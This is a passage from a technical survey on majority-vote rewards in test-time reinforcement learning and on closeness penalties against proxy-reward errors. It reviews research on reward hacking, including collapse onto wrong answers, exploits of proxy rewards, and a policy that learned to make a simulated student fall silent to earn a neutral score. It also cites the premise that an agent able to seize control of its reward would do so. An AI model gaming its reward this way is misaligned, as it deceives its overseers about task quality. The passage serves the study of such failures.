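Wang and colleagues also analyse how often the vote picks the correct answer. They take a question with two possible answers and an odd number m of independent samples, each correct with probability ρ. The probability that the vote goes against the model's more probable answer is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This is Hoeffding's inequality. If ρ is above ½, the vote converges on the truth as m grows. If ρ is below ½, it converges on the wrong answer at the same rate. With ρ = 0.4, the correct answer wins about 12% of votes among 33 samples and about 1% among 129. (The bound is loose. It gives 52% and 8%.)

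With more than two answers, the correct one needs only to be the most probable, not to have a majority. By the same inequality, an answer whose probability is lower by g gets at least as many votes in m samples with probability at most exp(−mg²/2). For the lead of 0.10 in the example, this bound falls below 1% at about 900 samples.

Over many questions, the share of wrong labels approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the trained model's error, and this second share remains in the bound however many samples or questions there are. They conclude that one generally can't identify these questions without outside information, because a confident wrong majority looks just like a confident right one.

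Their analysis holds the sampling policy fixed during each update, so it doesn't predict whether wrong majorities become more or less common over a whole training run. When they followed one model on 83 problems from the AMC, an American school competition, it solved most of the problems its initial vote had solved, and occasionally others. It got worse on some problems, which they attribute to repeated reinforcement of a wrong majority.

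### Collapse in theory and in training

In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state as a proposition that rewarding the majority answer makes the probability of the model's most probable answer converge to 1, and that the result is reward hacking if that answer is wrong. As long as the vote identifies the most probable answer, each update makes that answer more probable, so it wins the next vote too.

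The proof has no KL term and gives every output its own parameter, so training on one question cannot affect another. Leaving out the KL term is harmless for the experiments, where the penalty weight was 0.0001 and the limit on log-ratios would be 10,000 nats. Using separate parameters excludes a worse failure, in which the model answers "0" to every mathematics problem and wins every vote. If "0" starts out rare, training on separate questions would never lead to this failure, but training a network with shared parameters might.

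Zhang and colleagues' training curves for Qwen2.5-3B show performance collapsing as training on majority votes continued. But in their results table, TTRL, which trains on these votes, scored 67.8% on MATH-500, compared with 63.6% before training and 67.4% for GRPO with true answers. Training on majority votes evidently works for a while, but a developer without labelled questions would have trouble knowing when to stop.

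Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at the end of a fixed training budget rather than at a favourable stopping point. TTRL collapsed before the end in 3 of 30 combinations of model and test, and RENT, a method that directly rewards certainty, collapsed in 11. Accuracy also fell sharply in some runs that finished. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, TTRL reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%.

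Their scores on AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems a year, suggest that the surviving models had also become almost certain of their answers. Each score is an average over 32 samples per problem, so it could take nearly any value. Yet after training with TTRL or their own method, 12 of the 16 available scores are multiples of one thirtieth, while none of the ten scores before training are. A model would get such a score if it gave the same answer to a problem every time. For example, scores of 3.3%, 13.3% and 20.0% would mean it was right on one, four and six problems.

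Training on true answers also makes a model's outputs less varied, so a loss of variety does not by itself show that voting has reinforced wrong answers. On MATH-500, Zhang and colleagues measured the entropy of the reasoning text, which reflects how varied it is, as 0.150 for the original model, 0.065 after TTRL and 0.033 after GRPO with true answers. The difference is that TTRL makes the model more certain of whichever answer wins the vote, even if it is wrong.

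### Abstaining from weak votes

Several repairs from 2026 address votes with no clear winner, which GRPO can make surprisingly influential. If a fraction f of a group gives the winning answer, each of those outputs has an advantage of √((1−f)/f). That is 0.33 when 90% agree and 3 when only 10% do. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that a few wrong solutions can therefore have a large effect. The effect is less extreme when summed over the winning outputs, because the total push is the same at 10% agreement as at 90%, and largest at 50%.

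The SCRL method declares a winner only if an answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalises answers with less than 12.5% of the votes if the model was unusually uncertain while writing them, measured by the entropy of its next-token distribution. A further term slightly favours answers the model wrote with more certainty.

In the running example the lead is 10 points, so SCRL should abstain. But the count varies with 32 samples, and the leader would meet both conditions in nearly 40% of votes and the runner-up in about 6%. Over dozens of passes through the same question, abstention slows the leader's growth but does not stop it.

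The formula has another weakness when no answer wins and none is rare enough to penalise, because only the certainty term remains. That term has a weight of 0.1, but GRPO cancels this weight by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. As written, the method then trains at full strength towards whichever answer the model was most certain of.

The results below are percentages and use 32 samples per question. Minerva is a set of science and mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

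| Test | Qwen2.5-3B, TTRL | Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 2.6 | 8.4 | 16.8 | 26.9 |
| AMC | 39.4 | 41.5 | 65.7 | 66.9 |
| MATH-500 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| Minerva | 31.6 | 29.5 | 14.5 | 41.6 |
| GPQA | 25.0 | 25.7 | 25.5 | 25.4 |
| Average | 33.1 | 34.7 | 41.6 | 49.3 |

Most of the larger model's average gain of 7.7 points comes from Minerva, where TTRL broke down during training and the table shows TTRL's best score before the breakdown. On the other four tests, the average gain is 2.8 points, nearly all from AIME. With 64 samples per question, the smaller model's average gain falls from 1.6 points to 0.7. This fits the idea that SCRL mainly protects against noise in the votes, since extra samples also reduce that noise.

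Wang and colleagues keep weak votes but reduce their effect. Their method trains with DPO on pairs of solutions, one that matches the chosen answer and one that doesn't. When agreement is low, it gives more weight to pairs the model already ranks in the labelled order, which makes the update smaller. The method also stores the model's solutions the first time all samples for a question agree. If a later vote disagrees, it trains on the stored solutions instead. This prevents forgetting but also preserves an early unanimous mistake. The reference moves to the current policy at every step, so nothing in the method limits total drift.

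The new method matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of 30 settings, including two where all four methods collapsed. The clearest improvement was on the MMLU-Pro questions where TTRL had fallen to 10.9%. The new method reached 45.3% on these, above the untrained model's 39.5%.

### Voting twice

A strong but wrong majority passes any test of agreement. Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, try to expose such majorities by disturbing the model. After an ordinary round of sampling, they take a temporary copy of the model and apply one training step that lowers the probability of the tokens it was most sure of. The altered copy then produces a second set of solutions. If an answer has shares p₀ and p₁ in the two rounds, its score is the harmonic mean

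2p₀p₁/(p₀ + p₁)

which is high only if both shares are high. Solutions with the highest-scoring answer earn 1, and those that match only the first round's majority earn 0.5.

If the second round changes the shares in the example from 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 to 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, the leader scores 0.36 and the runner-up 0.37, so the label changes. If the shares only flatten to 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, the leader stays ahead by 0.41 to 0.34. The repair therefore depends on wrong answers losing more support than correct ones when the model is disturbed. That seems plausible for a shallow habit, but less so for a misconception that affects all of the model's reasoning.

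Du and colleagues trained three models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and averaged each model's accuracy over eight tests. The last column shows the results for GRPO with the true answers.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | Dual Consensus | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.3 | 27.8 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |

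TTRL gave the Llama model almost no gain on average and lowered its accuracy on grade-school arithmetic from 76.1% to 71.8%, while the second vote gave nearly the same gain as training on true answers. For the largest model, the second vote improved on TTRL by only 0.7 points and remained 2.6 points below training on true answers. The extra round of samples also adds computation to every update.

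### Rewarding more than the winner

The remaining repairs keep information that a majority vote discards. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) introduces DARE, which divides each answer's vote count by the model's uncertainty and rewards the answer by its share of the adjusted votes. It then adds a bonus for infrequent but confident answers and removes very rare ones. In the paper's example, a correct answer with 4 votes earns a reward of 0.24 before the bonus, whereas majority voting would give it nothing because another answer has 7 votes.

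If the model is equally uncertain about every answer, the first part is plain vote share, which pushes the leading answer's probability towards 1, as in the table of frozen and fresh votes. The bonus does not help in that case, because GRPO's rescaling restores the differences in reward that the bonus shrinks. DARE can rescue a minority answer only if the model was more certain while writing it. Its theoretical justification also assumes that more probable answers are more likely to be correct, which is false when the majority is wrong.

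DARE nevertheless scored higher than TTRL on all five tests with both models. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DARE's accuracy was 19.8% against TTRL's 15.8% on AIME 2024, 50.2% against 47.3% on AMC, and 73.6% against 73.0% on MATH-500. The average gain over the five tests was 2.6 points with that model and 2.0 with Qwen3-1.7B.

CoRE, the method of Mehrish and Vascon, also compares the solutions themselves. It links solutions with the same answer, more strongly if their wording is similar and the model was confident, and looks for the most tightly connected group. Without the confidence weights, a correct group of n solutions overtakes a wrong group of m only if its links are stronger by a factor of more than (m−1)/(n−1). For 8 correct solutions against 24 wrong ones, the factor is 3.3. CoRE compares wording using word-frequency vectors, for which its similarity measure ranges only from 0.5 to 1,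 so similar wording can at most double the strength of a link. The correct group can therefore win only if the model was also more confident in the correct solutions, and the method fails if it was more confident in the wrong ones.

Over the 42 settings, CoRE improved accuracy by 21.7 points on average, against 20.4 for TTRL. The results on GPQA were erratic. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TTRL lowered accuracy from 23.5% to 21.2% while CoRE raised it to 28.7%, but a simple vote weighted by confidence reached 36.2%. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, TTRL reached 27.6% and CoRE 23.6%.

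The repeated runs in that work also show how noisy these comparisons are. Three runs of TTRL with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024 averaged 20.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. DARE's advantage on the same test with the same model is 4.0 points, less than that standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues propose a reward based on whether the intermediate steps of a solution already point to its final answer. On MATH-500, it beat TTRL by 0.2 to 0.4 points, which is one or two problems out of 500.

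All these repairs take their extra evidence from the model that made the mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and gains votes in each round, and uses an outside tool to verify answers before they count towards the consensus. This check can overturn even a unanimous vote, provided that a tool can check the answer.

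## When staying close protects against a wrong reward

A tool can verify a sum or run a program, but most requests have no such check, so training relies on a proxy reward that is wrong for some outputs. Developers add a penalty for drifting from the reference policy to limit the damage. They reason that the penalty keeps drift small and that small drift keeps the true reward high. Limits on drift such as R/β and log N support the first claim. Whether the second holds depends on which outputs the proxy overrates, by how much, and how often the reference policy produces them.

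### From drift to true reward

Write r for the proxy reward and r* for the true reward, and let R* be the range of r*. The square-root limit on reward gains, which comes from Pinsker's inequality, applies to the true reward as well, and to losses as much as gains:

|E_π[r*] − E_{π0}[r*]| ≤ R* √(KL(π‖π0)/2)

Aminian and colleagues use this inequality to limit gains in true reward. It makes no assumption about the proxy.

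The guarantee is useful only for very small drift. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, the KL divergence must be at most 0.02 nats to guarantee that the true reward falls by no more than 0.1. At 2 nats, the bound equals the whole range of the reward, so it offers no protection. In the running example, the optimum for the proxy reward alone at β = 0.1 is just past this point, at 2.2 nats. The exploit C then has a probability of 0.86, and the true reward is 0.078 instead of 0.465.

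KL divergence permits this because it grows only with the logarithm of a probability ratio. Moving all the probability to an output with reference probability p costs only log(1/p) nats, or 13.8 for an output that the reference policy produces one time in a million. Partial moves cost much less. If a policy raises the probability of some group of outputs from p to q, and otherwise changes as little as possible, the divergence is

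q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A drift of one nat is enough to raise the probability of C to 0.56, or that of the one-in-a-million output to about 0.095. To keep the rare output below 1%, the drift can be no more than about 0.08 nats.

For the exact optimum π*, there is a simple test of whether weakening the penalty helps. Differentiating the expected true reward with respect to 1/β gives

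dE_{π*}[r*] / d(1/β) = Cov_{π*}(r, r*)

As β decreases, the true reward rises as long as it has a positive covariance with the proxy under the optimal policy at the current β. In the example, the covariance is already −0.005 under the reference policy, so no value of β improves on 0.465. If C instead had a reference probability of 0.01 and B had the other 0.04, the covariance would start at about +0.005. The true reward would then rise from 0.481 to 0.487 at β ≈ 0.46, before falling to 0.250 at β = 0.1. Staying close to the reference policy helps in this second case because the proxy is informative about typical outputs and the exploit is rare.

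### Errors with heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how often very large errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in x.

Suppose a policy takes all outputs with a proxy reward above some large t and raises their total probability to 1/t. Outputs worth at least t now appear once in every t draws, so the average proxy reward rises by about 1 or more. The cost is roughly

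(1/t) log((1/t) / P(r > t))

where P is the probability under the reference policy. If P(r > t) = exp(−t), the cost stays near 1 nat however large t is. If P(r > t) = 1/t³, the cost is about 0.013 nats at t = 1,000 and tends to zero as t grows. Replacing 1/t with c/t makes the gain as large as one likes. With a heavy-tailed proxy, there are therefore policies with an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no drift.

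Kwa and colleagues also prove that a light-tailed true reward can hardly change when drift is close to zero. If the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed but the true reward is light-tailed, the proxy reward can go to infinity while the true reward stays at about the reference policy's level. They call this "catastrophic" because optimisation achieves nothing, not because the outputs become worse than before. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true reward. It shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them. The formula for the penalised optimum can't be used in this case, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite and the objective has no maximum for any β.

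Kwa and colleagues have a positive result for light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward. If the true reward has no upper limit, it grows without limit as β goes to zero. Independence makes this work, because exp((r* + error)/β) splits into two factors and the optimum reweights the true reward as though there were no error. (The tails must also be thinner than an exponential, or the objective again has no maximum once β is small.)

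If the error is not independent of the true reward, light tails are not enough to keep the true reward rising with the proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 where the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. Selecting for ever higher proxy rewards then picks mediocre outputs with large errors. The average true reward tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the better outputs in this range need a smaller error to reach a given proxy reward. With either limit, the average true reward stops rising.

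Measurements by Kwa and colleagues suggest that current reward models are light-tailed. Scores from Starling 7B, an open reward model, were approximately normally distributed across 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If a policy used the best sequence 1% of the time, it would drift by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. But the search covered a tiny part of the space, and light-tailed rewards don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also cite experiments in which optimising a learned reward lowered the true reward, and they suspect that the errors there depended on the true reward.

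A reward with upper and lower limits can't be heavy-tailed, so an MBR score with a utility between 0 and 1 avoids this failure. Clipping a learned reward also avoids it, but may introduce a new error. An agent that trades shares, for example, would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the clipping point. But training on the proxy reward in the earlier example still fails at β = 0.1, even though that reward never exceeds 1.

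### References that imitate people

The policy can move to C because the reference policy sometimes produces it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reference policy that learned by imitation will sometimes produce outputs like C even if the people it imitates never would.

Their argument starts from the fact that developers trust the people, while the penalty keeps the policy close to a model of them. Good imitation makes KL(people‖model) small and the penalty makes KL(policy‖model) small, but neither limits KL(policy‖people). If people never take some action, and the model and the policy both take it with probability 0.01, then KL(people‖model) is about 0.01, KL(policy‖model) is zero and KL(policy‖people) is infinite.

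A careful imitator also has to give some probability to behaviour that it has no evidence against. Cohen and colleagues formalise this with an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program as a possible model of the people it imitates and starts by giving shorter programs more weight. Each program has a twin that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then maximises the reward. If the twin is L bits longer, it starts with at least 2^(−L) of the original's weight, and no data from before the event can change that ratio. A policy that follows the twins after the event therefore has a divergence from the imitator of at most L log 2 nats over its whole future, which is about 14 nats when L is 20. This is the log(1/p) divergence again, but p is now the probability of a way of behaving instead of a single output.

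The extra length is small if the event is easy to describe and the reward is simple to compute. It doesn't depend on what the people did, and more training data helps only because the simplest new events occur in it and are then no longer new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their conclusion that this is dangerous also requires the premise that policies with nearly the maximum reward are bad. They take this premise from earlier work, which argues that an agent able to seize control of its own reward would do so.

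Nobody trains the ideal imitator, so an experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The policy played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The experiment used a strict limit on KL divergence for each 256-token conversation instead of a penalty. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then mostly said nothing too, and an empty reply earned a safe, neutral reward of 0.5. The policy used most of the 20 nats in the first few turns, because Mixtral predicts more silence once a conversation has fallen silent.

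GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons, and to a 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. Making conversations longer while keeping the same total limit didn't weaken the effect. Empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, although the divergence per token was lower. Low divergence per token therefore gives little assurance, and developers should look at the total.

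The experiment confirms that a policy can switch an imitative model into a simple pattern that few people would follow, with little KL divergence from that model. Cohen and colleagues point out that it doesn't test whether the policies with the highest rewards are generally simple. The limits of 10 and 20 nats are also far too large for Pinsker's inequality to guarantee anything.

They don't conclude that KL divergence is a poor choice of measure. Under a limit on total variation distance (half the summed absolute differences in probability), only the actions that maximise the reward gain probability, even if the reference policy is perfect. With a limit of 0.1, C could rise from 0.05 to 0.15, and an exploit could rise just as easily from one in a million to 0.1. KL divergence at least penalises shifts towards rare outputs more heavily, and it keeps any output with zero probability under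 the reference policy at zero.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference with a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns. If the set contains the correct model, no action gets more probability than people give it, so any policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the people. The lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute this imitator, so they could not test it.

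### Coverage and the chi-squared penalty

In these failures, a policy raises the probability of a few outputs by a huge factor at a modest cost in KL divergence. A different measure is more sensitive to such factors. The coverage coefficient of a policy is

C(π) = E_π[π(y)/π0(y)] = Σ_y π(y)²/π0(y)

It equals 1 when π = π0, and 1/p for a policy that always returns an output with reference probability p. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use it because it shows how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error on outputs of the reference policy. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

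|E_π[r − r*]| ≤ ε √C(π)

In the example, the proxy is wrong only about C, so ε² = 0.05 × 1² and ε ≈ 0.224. The KL-penalised optimum at β = 0.1 has a coverage coefficient of 14.8, so the proxy's average error under that policy is at most 0.861, and the actual average error is 0.860.

Coverage is the chi-squared divergence up to a constant and a factor, so a developer can penalise it directly by maximising E_π[r] − (β/2)C(π). The optimum has

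π(y)/π0(y) = max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio grows linearly with the reward, whereas with a KL penalty it grows exponentially. For a reward of range R it can't exceed 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11, against about 22,000 for the KL penalty. An exploit with a reference probability of one in a million could rise to 11 in a million under the chi-squared penalty and to 2% under KL.

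At β = 0.1 in the example, the chi-squared penalty leaves C at 0.29 and the true reward at 0.41. Part of the improvement comes from a stronger penalty, since a KL penalty with β ≈ 0.24 also holds C at 0.29 and gives a true reward of 0.37. Both rewards are below the reference policy's 0.465.

The chi-squared penalty comes with a guarantee about the true reward. Since ε√C(π) is at most (β/2)C(π) + ε²/(2β), the penalty offsets the part of the possible error that grows with coverage. Comparing the optimum with any other policy π' then shows that its true reward is at least

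E_{π'}[r*] − βC(π') − ε²/β

If β = ε/√C(π'), the shortfall is at most 2ε√C(π'). When π' is the reference policy and β = ε, the true reward can fall by at most 2ε, which is 0.447 in the example. The actual fall at that β is 0.022.

Huang and colleagues turn this into a variant of DPO by replacing each log-ratio in the loss with the ratio plus its logarithm. They prove that, given enough preference data, the trained policy performs nearly as well as any policy that the reference covers well. Ordinary DPO may need data that covers every policy it could produce. Their theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the network can represent the optimum. The error bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward, and the best β depends on unknown quantities.

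No method can avoid the dependence on coverage. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that any selection rule will, for some rewards, achieve a true reward at least ¼ε√C below a good policy's. Here C is an upper limit on the good policy's coverage coefficient and is at least 16. If the best answer has a reference probability of 0.01 and ε is 0.1, the unavoidable loss is 0.25, however much computation is used.

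Best-of-N makes an output at most N times as probable as the reference policy does, so its coverage coefficient is at most N. This bound limits the damage from a wrong reward when N is small, but it weakens as N grows. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N gets worse beyond some N, and that even a well-chosen N gives the best possible guarantee only under a strict form of coverage. Their alternative draws from the chi-squared optimum by rejection sampling. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, with OASST as the reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the accuracy of their method levelled off.

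### Judging by win rate

Best-of-N looks better under a different standard of success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* objects that developers rarely observe a numerical true reward. Instead, they see which of two answers people prefer, and they usually report how often a new policy's answers beat a baseline. Squared error is also an odd way to judge a proxy for best-of-N, because multiplying the proxy by ten changes its squared error but not the output that best-of-N selects.

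The paper therefore measures the proxy by how often it misranks a pair of reference outputs, and a policy by its win rate against the reference, counting a tie as half a win. It proves that, by these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal in both answer quality and the number of samples it needs, and that the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse. Best-of-N is still prone to reward hacking at large N. The paper addresses this by penalising only the probability that a policy gives an output beyond M times its reference probability. With suitable tuning, the win rate then doesn't decline as N grows.

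The two standards differ even in the running example. The proxy misjudges a pair only when exactly one of the two outputs is C, which happens 9.5% of the time.

| N | Win rate against the reference | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.465 |
| 2 | 0.601 | 0.483 |
| 4 | 0.640 | 0.468 |
| 16 | 0.388 | 0.264 |

Win rate is highest at N = 4, but expected true reward is highest at N = 2. A comparison with C counts as one loss however bad C is, so the win rates in the table would be the same if C had a true reward of −100. Win rate may be a reasonable standard for ordinary chat, where a bad answer is only disappointing, but it can't support a claim that staying close prevents serious harm.

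### Pessimistic selection

A penalty on the whole distribution treats a rare excellent answer and a rare exploit alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead reduce the reward of individual outputs that look unfamiliar to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The prediction error α(y) is low for familiar kinds of text and high for unfamiliar ones, and the selection rule picks the sample with the highest value of

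r(y) − λα(y)

They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and OASST, and trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K's training questions. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512. BigBench-Hard is a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
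| Reward minus unfamiliarity | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

Pessimism removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, using the penalty alone worked better than combining it with the reward. MBR decoding also beat best-of-N when the proxy was nearly useless, perhaps because typicality was again a better guide to quality than the reward. Selection by familiarity alone reached 79.8% on GSM8K at N = 512 when the small network predicted the reward model's features, but only 72.9% when it predicted those of a random network.

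Yu and colleagues prove that pessimism beats best-of-N in a simplified setting with linear rewards, under conditions they describe as somewhat strong. The method also depends on the reward model overrating unfamiliar responses rather than familiar ones. If the reward model overrates a common kind of mistake, that mistake is familiar and receives almost no penalty.

### The adversary behind the penalty

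An ordinary closeness penalty is also a form of pessimism. Ichihara and colleagues use a result by Brekelmans and colleagues (2022) to show that maximising E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0) is the same as maximising the worst-case value of E_π[r − Δ], where an imagined adversary may subtract any error Δ from the set

{Δ : Σ_y π0(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1}

The proof uses the fact that the numbers π0(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) add up to at most 1. The divergence of π from them therefore can't be negative, so E_π[Δ] ≤ β KL(π‖π0). The adversary reaches this limit by choosing Δ = β log(π/π0). If the proxy's real error is in the set, any policy's true reward is at least its penalised objective.

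The set allows the proxy to overrate an output by a large amount only if that output is improbable. No term of the sum can exceed 1, so Δ(y) is at most β log(1/π0(y)). At β = 0.1 this bound is 0.30 for C, but the proxy overrates C by 1.0, so its error falls outside the set. The proxy also can't overrate outputs on average, because the convexity of exp would then make the sum exceed 1.

A constant shift can repair this, since subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the optimal policy. If the real error is e(y), subtracting

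k = β log Σ_y π0(y) exp(e(y)/β)

from the whole proxy brings the remaining error into the set. The optimum's true reward is then at least β log Z − k, where Z is the normalising constant from the formula for π*. In the example this guarantees 0.443 at β = 1, where the actual value is 0.457, but only 0.015 at β = 0.1, where the actual value is 0.078. A developer who doesn't know the errors can't calculate k, so in practice the worst-case reading explains what a penalty assumes but doesn't certify a particular model.

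For the Wasserstein penalty, Ichihara and colleagues prove a corresponding result with a different set:

{Δ : |Δ(y) − Δ(y')| ≤ c(y, y') for every pair of outputs}

The adversary subtracts βΔ(y) from the reward and adds back the average of βΔ under the reference policy, so only differences in error matter. The proxy's errors on two outputs may differ by at most β times the distance between them. This assumes that the proxy makes similar mistakes about similar texts, which seems plausible for paraphrases. The limit doesn't depend on the reference probabilities, and Ichihara and colleagues suggest that this is why the Wasserstein penalty did better than KL when those probabilities were only weakly related to the reward.

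In the example, the error is 1.0 for C and zero for the other outputs, each at a distance of 0.9 from C. The set includes this error only if β is at least 1.11. But the transport-penalised policy already stays at the reference when β is above 1, so the guarantee applies only when it is no longer needed. A β between 0.67 and 1 also keeps the policy from moving to C, although the guarantee doesn't apply there.

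Ichihara and colleagues hold that both guarantees cover only the stochastic version of the selection rule, which may return a probability distribution over the samples. The theorems concern a maximum over all distributions, whereas MBR-BoN must choose a single output. This seems too cautious, because the limit on E_π[Δ] holds for each policy separately, including one that always returns y. A rule restricted to single outputs therefore still picks the output with the best guarantee, though a mixture of outputs might have a better one. The Wasserstein penalty is also certain to match the worst case exactly only if its cost obeys the triangle inequality, and the cosine cost in their experiments doesn't. The penalty is then sometimes larger than the worst case, which makes the guarantee looser but still valid.

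The guarantee did not lead to better results. Averaged over the fifteen combinations of dataset and reward model, the stochastic Wasserstein rule won 50.0% of comparisons with best-of-N, while MBR-BoN won 51.8%.

### What the MBR term adds

The MBR term can prevent C from being chosen because C is unlike the reference policy's other outputs. This protection is limited because the penalty 1 − s(y) never exceeds 1 for a utility between 0 and 1. If C's proxy reward were 10 instead of 1, MBR-BoN would need a weight above 22 to reject it. An MBR term therefore works best with a bounded reward. A KL penalty on a single output grows without limit as the output gets rarer under the reference policy.

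The MBR term might also help prevent exploits like the silent teacher. Silence added to the policy's KL divergence only early in the conversation, because each empty reply made the next one more probable under the reference model. If a developer scored each reply against a fixed set of normal teaching samples, every empty reply would score poorly, however predictable it had become. This is a conjecture, since Cohen and colleagues tested only KL limits. The method would fail if the comparison samples continued the silent conversation, because most of them would be empty too.

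The chi-squared guarantees weaken as the policy moves away from the reference. But when the frozen MBR score is the whole reward, a fixed Wasserstein distance bounds its error against human answers, no matter how far the policy moves.

None of this helps with an error that most of the samples share. If B is the only correct answer in the example and A1 and A2 share a mistake, training on the MBR score at β = 0.1 lowers accuracy from 0.40 to 0.198, even though the policy drifts only 0.158 nats. A larger MBR weight makes this worse, and a KL penalty can at best bring accuracy back to 0.40. Evidence drawn from people who mostly answer B would reverse the ranking.

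## How far models move in practice, with and without a penalty

Bounds such as R/β give the furthest a model could drift. We need experiments to measure how far trained models actually drift and how the true reward changes as they do.

### True reward against KL divergence

The usual way to plot how far models move comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting human judgements at every stage of training was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised policies against each proxy and plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence from the initial policy.

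With d = √KL(π‖π0), the gain in gold reward was close to

- d(a − b d) for best-of-N
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are fitted constants. With best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and vanishes at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it vanishes at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using N up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still held when they tried N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the damage came later. The size of the policy made little difference, since policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence.

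Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same gain, so a figure in nats is hard to interpret without knowing the method. Gao and colleagues point out that a change unrelated to the reward adds divergence without affecting quality, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a lot.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also varies the weight of the KL penalty. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged, so it worked like stopping training early. The paper's other experiments therefore set the penalty to zero. The paper warns that the penalty's failure to improve the gold reward may be sensitive to the training settings.

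*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, so performance can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their theory, responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most σ√(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which a fraction p suit any given prompt, and the policy has no information about the rest. Together these limits give

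gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Drift beyond log(1 + 2pM) nats, where M is the number of comparisons, therefore can't raise the limit on the gain. Even with p = 1, this is 9.9 nats for 10,000 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000, so thirty times as much data raises the limit by only 16%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The theory is less useful for setting a budget in advance, because p is a stylised quantity that nobody measures directly.

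### Dropping the penalty

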